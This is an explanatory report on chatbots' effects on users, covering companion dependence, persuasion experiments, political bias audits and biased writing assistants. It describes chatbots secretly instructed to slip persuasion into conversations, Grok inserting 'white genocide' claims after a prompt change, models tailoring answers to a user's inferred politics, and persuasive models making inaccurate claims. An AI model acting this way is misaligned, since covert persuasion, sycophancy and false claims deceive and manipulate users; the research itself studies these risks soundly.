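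Loneliness and chatbot use probably each increase the other. Moen (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Moen's article, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, is on an app company's website. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites an analysis of 21 papers that found the same two-way link.

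Moen also describes short experiments in which a session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. This is compatible with the long-term findings, since an hour's conversation can help someone through a bad evening without helping them make friends. Some people may also benefit for longer. In interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) found that the same system could intensify people's existing emotions, with good, neutral or bad results. The good and bad effects could cancel out in an average.

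Young people are a particular worry, but surveys of them also leave the cause unclear. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey by Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warn that they cannot tell whether loneliness led to the AI use or resulted from it. About 93% of everyone surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who use AI for company must have human friends too.

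Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England said they used chatbots for this, and nearly all of those who did also had help from elsewhere. In Kirk and colleagues' sample of British adults, a third had turned to AI for company or comfort at least once in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily. Even daily users are not necessarily dependent, and OpenAI estimates that only 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened attachment.

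### When a company changes the model

In one day, a company can change how a chatbot talks to a million people who confide in it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has studied two such changes. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's older models with GPT-5, which many people found colder and less flattering.

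Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that De Freitas and his colleagues compared 54,861 posts on the Replika and ChatGPT Reddit forums from the 30 days before and after a change to each product. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

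These are percentages of posts, so they can't show how many users grieved. Upset people post more, and people who post on a chatbot forum are probably more attached to the chatbot than most users. Some negative posts about GPT-5 may also have been ordinary complaints about a new product. But De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, had already interpreted the reaction to Replika's update as a response to a break in the companion's identity, which would explain why people wrote about it as if they had lost a friend. Phang and colleagues' survey offers weak support from outside Reddit, since ChatGPT's power users reported slightly more distress than others when its voice or personality changed.

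OpenAI restored GPT-4o, the most popular of the replaced models, for paying customers within days and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. De Freitas's data end in September 2025, so they don't cover reactions to the retirement.

The GPT-5 episode complicates the case for fixing sycophancy quickly, because some users had grown attached to the warmth that OpenAI reduced. If OpenAI's 0.15% figure was roughly right, about a million attached users faced the change in the same week. Keeping the old model available for a while gives people time to adjust, but it also leaves them exposed to that model's faults.

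Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (*“Death” of a Chatbot*, 2026) report that no companion platform has deliberately designed how users' relationships with its chatbots should end. They expect abrupt endings to become more common as governments require protections for vulnerable users, which China has begun to do through its rules on companion services. Some of the harm to users may therefore come from efforts to protect them.

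### Is it attachment, or addiction?

Psychologists disagree about whether these bonds amount to attachment or addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies. They conclude that the studies show meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

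Their standard for attachment comes from a theory of human relationships. A person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, misses it when separated and uses it as a secure base, drawing enough confidence from it to explore the world. Problematic use requires something different, such as losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life or continuing despite real harm. The divorced man who talks to a chatbot every night might meet neither standard. If the chatbot served as a secure base by giving him the confidence to go out and meet people, it would be doing him good.

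Unlike the sceptics, De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", according to Harvard D3, because they respond personally and are always available. In one study, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while people who used a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. But De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, so his disagreement with the sceptics is more about attachment than about harm.

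The review has its own weaknesses. The records of the original literature search had not survived, so the researchers reconstructed and checked their set of studies, which they acknowledge is not exhaustive. The review covers robots as well as chatbots. Its twelve studies did not demonstrate addiction, but they cannot rule it out.

The sceptics' complaint about measurement is more persuasive. Some researchers have written their own questionnaires on AI dependence, which focus on addiction symptoms such as craving and withdrawal. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that these may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. One withdrawal question in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asks whether people could imagine becoming irritable if they were prohibited from using their companion. A programmer might say the same about a coding assistant.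 According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, even the strong reactions to Replika's update resembled withdrawal but did not amount to a diagnosis.

Emotional dependence can be harmful even when it falls short of a clinical disorder. If the divorced man lets his old friendships lapse because he prefers a chatbot, that is a loss for him.

### How much of the dependence do chatbots cause?

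People could not depend on chatbots if chatbots did not exist, so the more useful questions are how much less dependence a different chatbot would produce and how much of the loneliness among dependent users would have occurred anyway.

Kirk and colleagues' experiment offers a partial answer about design. The warm versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points, but the average score across all versions was somewhere between 42 and 50. Most of the measured sadness therefore had little to do with the difference in warmth. (It may also be less dramatic than it looks, because people who feel nothing in particular often choose the middle of a scale.)

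The year-long study of Character.AI users suggests that the average effect on wellbeing is small, even if the whole link is causal. But neither study provides much evidence about the heaviest users, among whom dependence is probably most common. To measure how much a chatbot's design contributes to their dependence, a company could randomly give half of its heaviest users a version that was less warm, or that encouraged them to see friends, and follow both groups for six months. If 10% of those with the ordinary version became dependent and 8% of those with the altered one did, the difference in design would account for a fifth of the dependence in the first group. Without a trial like that, the evidence is too weak to tell whether the share is a fifth or four fifths.

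## Can a widely used chatbot shift what its users believe?

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated subjects. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok's developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's prompt, which told it to give a specific response on a political topic. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025) reports that the company blamed an employee. xAI promised to stop staff from changing the prompt without a review, and IT-Online reports that it also began publishing Grok's system prompts.

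The incident showed that one person with the right access can change what a chatbot tells all its users, but not that anyone believed the claims. They were so out of place that users noticed them almost at once. A more careful manipulator would have the chatbot raise a subject only where it fitted the conversation. In the best experiment on that approach, published in November 2026, it hardly changed people's views, although chatbots can be very persuasive when people choose to discuss politics with them.

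### How persuasive is a chatbot that tries?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of the question. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. According to the preprint, the conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

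Extra training made the most difference, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, the researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat a version of the much larger GPT-4o.

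Telling a model to use facts and evidence also made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Model size mattered less. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Personalisation, such as telling the model what the user already thought and why, added less than half a point on average.

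More persuasive models were also less accurate. Persuasive conversations tended to contain more factual claims, and when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, by AISI, the British government institute that took part in the study, suggests that a model making many claims eventually runs out of reliable ones.

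Studies disagree about whether conversation persuades people more than a written message does. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from interaction. It also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the individual, which agrees with the earlier findings. Hackenburg's samples were very large, so their result on conversation probably deserves more weight.

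Chatbots can influence views of candidates as well as policies, as Lin and colleagues showed in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). People in that study who distrusted AI were harder to persuade, according to Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

In all of these experiments, though, the researchers recruited people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot or read its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck", because they don't know how many people would choose to have a long, factual argument about politics with a chatbot if nobody asked them to.

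### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After the volunteers had used the chatbot for about four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

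For 1,422 people, the chatbot now had a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The instruction limited it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the user was already discussing a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. For example, someone who lost a job and asked for help with a budget might get the budget, followed by a remark that a basic income would support people between jobs. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, 632 people in those groups had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

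The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI) to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it relates to subjects people often discuss with chatbots. They also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, with 95% confidence intervals. The hypothetical vote counts people who supported a monthly payment of $1,500 as voting for it and everyone else as voting against it.

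| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in SD | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median length of the material on UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which can detect movement in the intended direction but not the opposite one. The researchers committed to that test in advance, so it is legitimate, but the true effect could be close to zero. Velez and colleagues compare the size of the estimated effect to that of a campaign advertisement on how people feel about a candidate.

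The comparison slightly favors the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while a participant's last covert message might have come weeks before the measurement. If the overt effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the British study, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, which is still four times the covert effect.

The covert effect showed no sign of growing. In seven weekly surveys, the difference between the groups ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD and was never significant. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of UBI, so the early surveys mostly measured people whom the chatbot had not yet tried to persuade. They can't show whether the effect would grow with frequent exposure.

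The researchers also used each person's earlier conversations to estimate how often the chatbot would have a chance to mention UBI. The third of people with the most predicted chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. This suggests that about one more persuasive conversation makes little difference, though it doesn't rule out an effect from 20 more.

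### Why did it have so little effect?

Many people in the covert group never received the message. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to see a mention of UBI, but the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Five weeks in, they added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and began suggesting financial topics on the home page. These changes nearly doubled the share who had seen a mention, to 60%. Without them, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

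Exposure was also uneven, because people differ widely in how often they discuss money and work with a chatbot. The covert group had about 65 conversations per person, so if the mentions had been spread at random, roughly 90% of people would have seen at least one.

However, lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between covert and overt persuasion. The secret instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% because some mentions of UBI were too hedged to count.) Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives an effect of 0.068 SD (interval 0.000 to 0.136) on people who received the message because of the instruction. This calculation assumes that the instruction affected people only through those conversations. Reaching everybody would therefore have roughly doubled the covert effect,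 but left it at about a fifth of the overt one.

The remaining difference probably comes from the kind of conversation people had. Two sentences about UBI in a discussion of household bills are much easier to ignore than several minutes of argument about UBI itself. A separate test by the same researchers supports this. Before the main experiment, they secretly instructed the chatbot either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account, and paid participants to discuss the subject with it. The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. Covert persuasion can therefore work fairly well, provided that people are discussing the subject itself.

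In that test, the effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant. A loss of about 16% a week fits these figures reasonably well. At that rate, the total effect of a weekly push of 0.01 SD would level off at around 0.06 SD. This estimate is rough because people might get used to an argument or start to resist it.

Velez and colleagues found a hint of the same fading in the UBI experiment. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a chance to discuss UBI within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one within a week. Participants' own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the researchers warn against treating the differences as causal. They had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how long the effects lasted, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

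### Did people notice?

People in the covert group were slightly more suspicious of their chatbot than people with the ordinary one. They were 0.13 SD more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, 0.12 SD more likely to call it biased, and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are small and only just statistically significant. The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the others and sent about as many messages, though the weekly payments gave them a reason to continue. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, so ordinary users might have noticed less.

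Overt persuasion was much easier to notice. People who had the overt conversation were 1.55 SD more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues also generated overtly persuasive replies to messages that had prompted a covert mention of UBI, then scored the overt and covert replies with a model that predicts which replies users will prefer. The overt replies scored 0.41 SD lower. A company that trained its chatbot on users' preferences would therefore tend to train it out of overt persuasion, unless the company deliberately rewarded persuasion.

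Suspicion also makes people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Orchinik and Rand showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. Also telling them which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference to how much their views changed.

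A company that wanted to influence its users would face a trade-off, because the more often and forcefully its chatbot argued, the more likely users would be to notice and discount what it said. But the trade-off is weaker for someone who doesn't mind losing customers. For example, a government that controlled a chatbot, or an employee who disliked a candidate, might accept some suspicion from users in the last week before an election.

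### What could a small shift do to an election?

Suppose 100 million people vote in an election between two candidates, and 30% of them use the same chatbot. If the chatbot persuades 1% of those users to switch from one candidate to the other, 300,000 votes move. The candidate it favours gains 0.3 percentage points and the opponent loses 0.3, so the margin shifts by 0.6 points. That would turn a 50.2% to 49.8% defeat into a victory, but it would not change the result of most elections.

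A 1% shift is similar to the 1-point change in the hypothetical vote on UBI, but that estimate is very uncertain. Its interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect, a small effect in the wrong direction, or an effect nearly four times the estimate. If 30% of voters used the chatbot, this interval would correspond to a change in the margin of between about 1 point in the wrong direction and 2.2 points in the intended one.

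There are reasons to expect a smaller effect than the central estimate in a real election. In the experiment, the arguments always opposed the person's existing view, whereas a chatbot that favoured one candidate would talk to many people who already supported that candidate. In an evenly divided electorate, only about half of its users would support the other candidate, so a 1-point effect on those people would change the overall margin by 0.3 points. Voters also tend to have firmer views on well-known candidates than on UBI, and they hear about the candidates from many other sources.

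On the other hand, Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train it to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that such training could have made it more effective. Velez and colleagues also mention that a company could have its chatbot draw on biased sources, but they did not test this. And some elections are decided by issues that voters know as little about as most Americans know about UBI.

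### How often does politics come up?

The main limit on this kind of persuasion appears to be how often people discuss the subject with a chatbot. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and around 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. At those rates, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss elections about once every 20 weeks and ask for a voting recommendation about once every 19 years.

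These averages can mislead in two ways. Some people discuss politics with a chatbot constantly, while others never do. Velez and colleagues point out that the frequent users are probably the most politically engaged, who are usually the hardest to persuade. A tiny share of conversations can also be a large number of them, since a service with 100 million conversations a day would receive 10,000 daily requests for voting advice if its users behaved like Claude's.

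The share of conversations about politics also rises as an election approaches. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Smaller elections have a similar but weaker effect. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that held them later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20%.

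Most of these people want information. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations in April and May ended in advice or a recommendation, and Anthropic reports that most people in the midterms asked about things like registering to vote or where candidates stood. But a biased chatbot could influence someone through its summary of the candidates' positions, without recommending a candidate. People who look something up may also be less certain about it than people whom a researcher recruits to discuss it, and so easier to influence.

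Chatbots could probably influence voters most in contests that get little attention. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing when voting on judges or ballot measures. They may know nothing about the candidates except what the chatbot tells them, and a few thousand votes can decide such a contest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democrat who asked Claude for strategic voting options, including in the race for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude linked to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than city council member Nithya Raman. The advice may have been reasonable given her stated aims, but many other voters with similar aims may have received the same recommendation.

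Companies can also make political subjects come up more often. The news digest and suggested topics that Velez and colleagues added were the same for every participant and contained no arguments about UBI, but they greatly increased the number of people the chatbot could try to persuade. A commercial chatbot that offered a daily news summary could have the same effect, even if the company had no political aim.

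### Drift that nobody intended

The main experiments here all instructed the model to persuade, so they are better evidence of what a company or a rogue employee could do on purpose than of persuasion that nobody intended. A model might favour one side of a debate because its training text did, or the people who rated its answers did. Without an instruction to bring up the subject, it would probably do so less often than the covert chatbot. But when a user asked about the subject directly, the slant could affect the whole answer instead of two sentences. It might also affect many subjects at once, and last for as long as the company kept using the same training methods.

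For these reasons, the 0.034 SD effect is neither an estimate of unintended drift nor an upper limit on it. The test on social media and mental health comes closer to measuring that drift, because it compared one-sided answers with balanced ones when people were already discussing the subject. But its 0.17 SD effect is probably larger than an unintended slant would produce, because the one-sided chatbot was told to make the best case it could and leave out the harms.

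Ordinary chatbots may also push their users' beliefs further apart, since sycophancy could reinforce opposing views without changing the average belief. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found no such polarisation, but it covered only single conversations.

To test for unintended drift, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two ordinary models with different political leanings, let them use it for a year, and compare their views. The study would have to be large. With about 2,600 people completing the final survey, Velez and colleagues could reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 SD. Detecting 0.02 SD with similar surveys would take around 16,000 people. A company with a billion users could easily recruit that many, but Velez and colleagues had to email almost five million voters to find their 3,160 participants.

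## How does a slight bias add up across many users?

A researcher can find out whether a chatbot's answers lean one way by asking it the same question thousands of times in an afternoon, but finding out whether the chatbot has changed its users' beliefs takes thousands of people and months of surveys.

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot which of two equally good banks to use, and it recommends the first bank 52% of the time. A fair chatbot would recommend that bank about 500,000 times, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 500. The biased one recommends it about 520,000 times, 40 standard deviations more, so chance cannot explain the difference. But someone who asked 100 times would learn almost nothing, since even a fair chatbot would recommend the first bank 52 times or more in about 38% of such tests. A researcher would need about 4,900 answers to have an 80% chance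 of detecting the bias.

We can be certain of the slant without knowing how much harm it does. If one user in ten follows the advice, the 20,000 extra recommendations bring the first bank 2,000 extra customers. Those customers are no worse off, because the banks are equally good, but the other bank loses their business and may never learn why.

### How researchers find a slant

For most real questions, nobody knows how often a fair model would give each answer. Researchers therefore often use paired prompts, which are identical except for one detail that should not affect the answer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social background but kept the clinical facts the same. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, the models recommended mental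 health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

A ratio of six or seven is not small, but a doctor who saw just one of these recommendations might well take it for ordinary caution, because the bias appears only when someone compares the versions. No real patient received the advice, so the study measured the models' text and not its effect on care. But people do sometimes follow a biased model. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI with a known bias. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

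Researchers have long used paired CVs to study discrimination by employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to 14 models, testing each for racial bias with 24,024 pairs of applications. It found that the direction of the bias had reversed between older and newer models, so an audit of last year's model could get even the direction of this year's bias wrong. The paper also cites a human benchmark from 2004, in which American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names about 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names. The gap was only about 3 percentage points, because most applicants in both groups got no callback.

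Paired tests can mislead if the two members of a pair differ in more than the trait being tested. *Fragile preferences* found that GPT-4o-mini chose the female candidate in 54.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman. But it chose the candidate in its preferred list position 92.8% of the time. A researcher who always listed the woman in that position would have concluded that the model was overwhelmingly biased towards women. Listing each pair in both orders avoids this error.

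Asking the same questions repeatedly also shows whether a slant is stable. For the 2024 American election, MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025).

### Are chatbots politically slanted?

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's own test, which has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for faults such as covering only one side, stating political opinions as the tested model's own, or amplifying the user's anger. At worst, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Most of the bias appeared in answers to emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones.

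OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and homework. If ChatGPT's users discussed politics as often as Claude's American users did in September 2026, at most about one in 575 political answers would show any sign of bias, which is still low. But a grader that reads each answer separately would probably pass one that gave three good arguments for one side and two for the other, even if the same side got the extra argument every time.

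An independent test in June 2026 gave a very different impression. The Washington Post asked leading models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then sorted the arguments into left-leaning and right-leaning. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With so few questions, the difference between Claude and Grok is about one answer.

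OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that people don't normally use its products this way. The 30-word limit leaves little room for a second opinion, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested models on tasks closer to ordinary use. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, they asked six models to write texts such as essays and blog posts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals. They combined each proposal with 77 kinds of task and three ways of framing the request, which produced 148,302 texts. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. ChatGPT wrote neutral or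 ambivalent text more often than the other models, whereas another test found it the most one-sided of the leading chatbots, though the two tests may have used different versions.

A model's answers also depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the standard questionnaires, and all six leaned left. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models moved right of centre on the main set of questions. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat made much less difference. When the researchers gave no identity and asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time.

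Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that such tests partly measure sycophancy towards an imagined researcher. Some of the shift may also occur simply because a model reads "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Whatever the cause, a chatbot that leans left with everybody pushes the average opinion left, while one that leans towards each user's existing views may mainly drive users further apart.

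Measured bias also depends on which model grades the answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which found that a model's neutrality varies with the language of the question, reports that Gemini rated 14.5% of answers as not even-handed, while an OpenAI model rated fewer that way. The researchers checked 12 disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar problem with GPT-5, which sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one did not do what the user asked.

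Better graders would not settle what counts as neutral. In the Post's test, Gemini presented both sides even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and no other model offered an argument in favour. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so balance would distort the facts. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values people care about. But in an earlier survey of 10,000 Americans, people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position. A test can measure bias against an even split, public opinion or expert opinion, and the same answer could be biased by one standard and fair by another. For example, GPT-5.5's opposition to the death penalty could count as bias when measured against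 public opinion, because most Americans don't share it.

None of these tests measured an effect on voters. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that language models leaned left on German politics, and noted that the parliamentary election result differed greatly from the models' preferences. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were probably not a primary influence on voters. But it is weak evidence against a small influence, because nobody knows what the result would have been without chatbots.

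### What happens when people write with a biased assistant?

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an email or essay may take on its slant without asking for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. Whenever the others paused, they saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set to argue for one side.

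People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Only 10% of people whose assistant agreed with them, and 30% of those whose assistant did not, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

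Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several from the first study, published two more experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first of these, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that those who wrote with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions moved towards its view. Reading the same arguments in a list beforehand had less effect, so something about writing alongside the suggestions must have added to their influence.

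In the second experiment, researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Across the research, about three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

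Warning people about the bias, either before they wrote or immediately afterwards, didn't reduce the shift in their views. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found the same for a chatbot that took the user's side in personal problems. Orchinik and Rand's warning, by contrast, halved the effect of an openly persuasive chatbot. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of coloured cells with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type. In a later phase, people who had received no warning got 24% of those patterns wrong, those who had been told about possible errors got 15% wrong, and those who had never had the AI's help got 6% wrong. Perhaps a warning works when people can check the answer or can see that a chatbot is arguing with them, and a half-finished sentence that appears as they type gives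 them less to resist.

Biased chatbots can also affect practical decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Republicans and Democrats to act as a mayor and divide money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Participants chose an initial split, discussed it with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version took 6.6% from public safety. About 54% of people given a biased version recognised the bias, but they were influenced about as much as those who didn't, though the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

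These experiments all used strong biases and measured people soon after a single session. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 86% of the assistant's full sentences supported the intended side and 8% were balanced, so it favoured that side by at least 80 percentage points. An assistant that supported one side 52% of the time and the other 48% would favour it by 4 points, a twentieth as much. If the influence shrank in proportion, an effect of 0.2 SD would fall to 0.01 SD. Among a million people evenly divided on a question, with opinions in a bell curve, that would move about 4,000 to the favoured side.

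Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of writing experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania are enough to flip an election. By this estimate, an assistant with a 52% slant would sway that many only if five million evenly divided people used it to write about the election. This assumes that the effect is proportional to the slant, which is only a guess, and the effect may fade. Still, a slight bias would need very wide reach to flip an election.

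### Do chatbots make everyone's ideas alike?

A shared model could also narrow the range of ideas people meet, even if it favoured no political side. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They argued that models repeat themselves and one another, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term.

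Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 15 newer models and some of the original data. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones instead of two clusters. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers and 90.2% of those from the original data, where weaving accounted for only 3.3%. The original description was wrong, but the correction makes this example look more uniform. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

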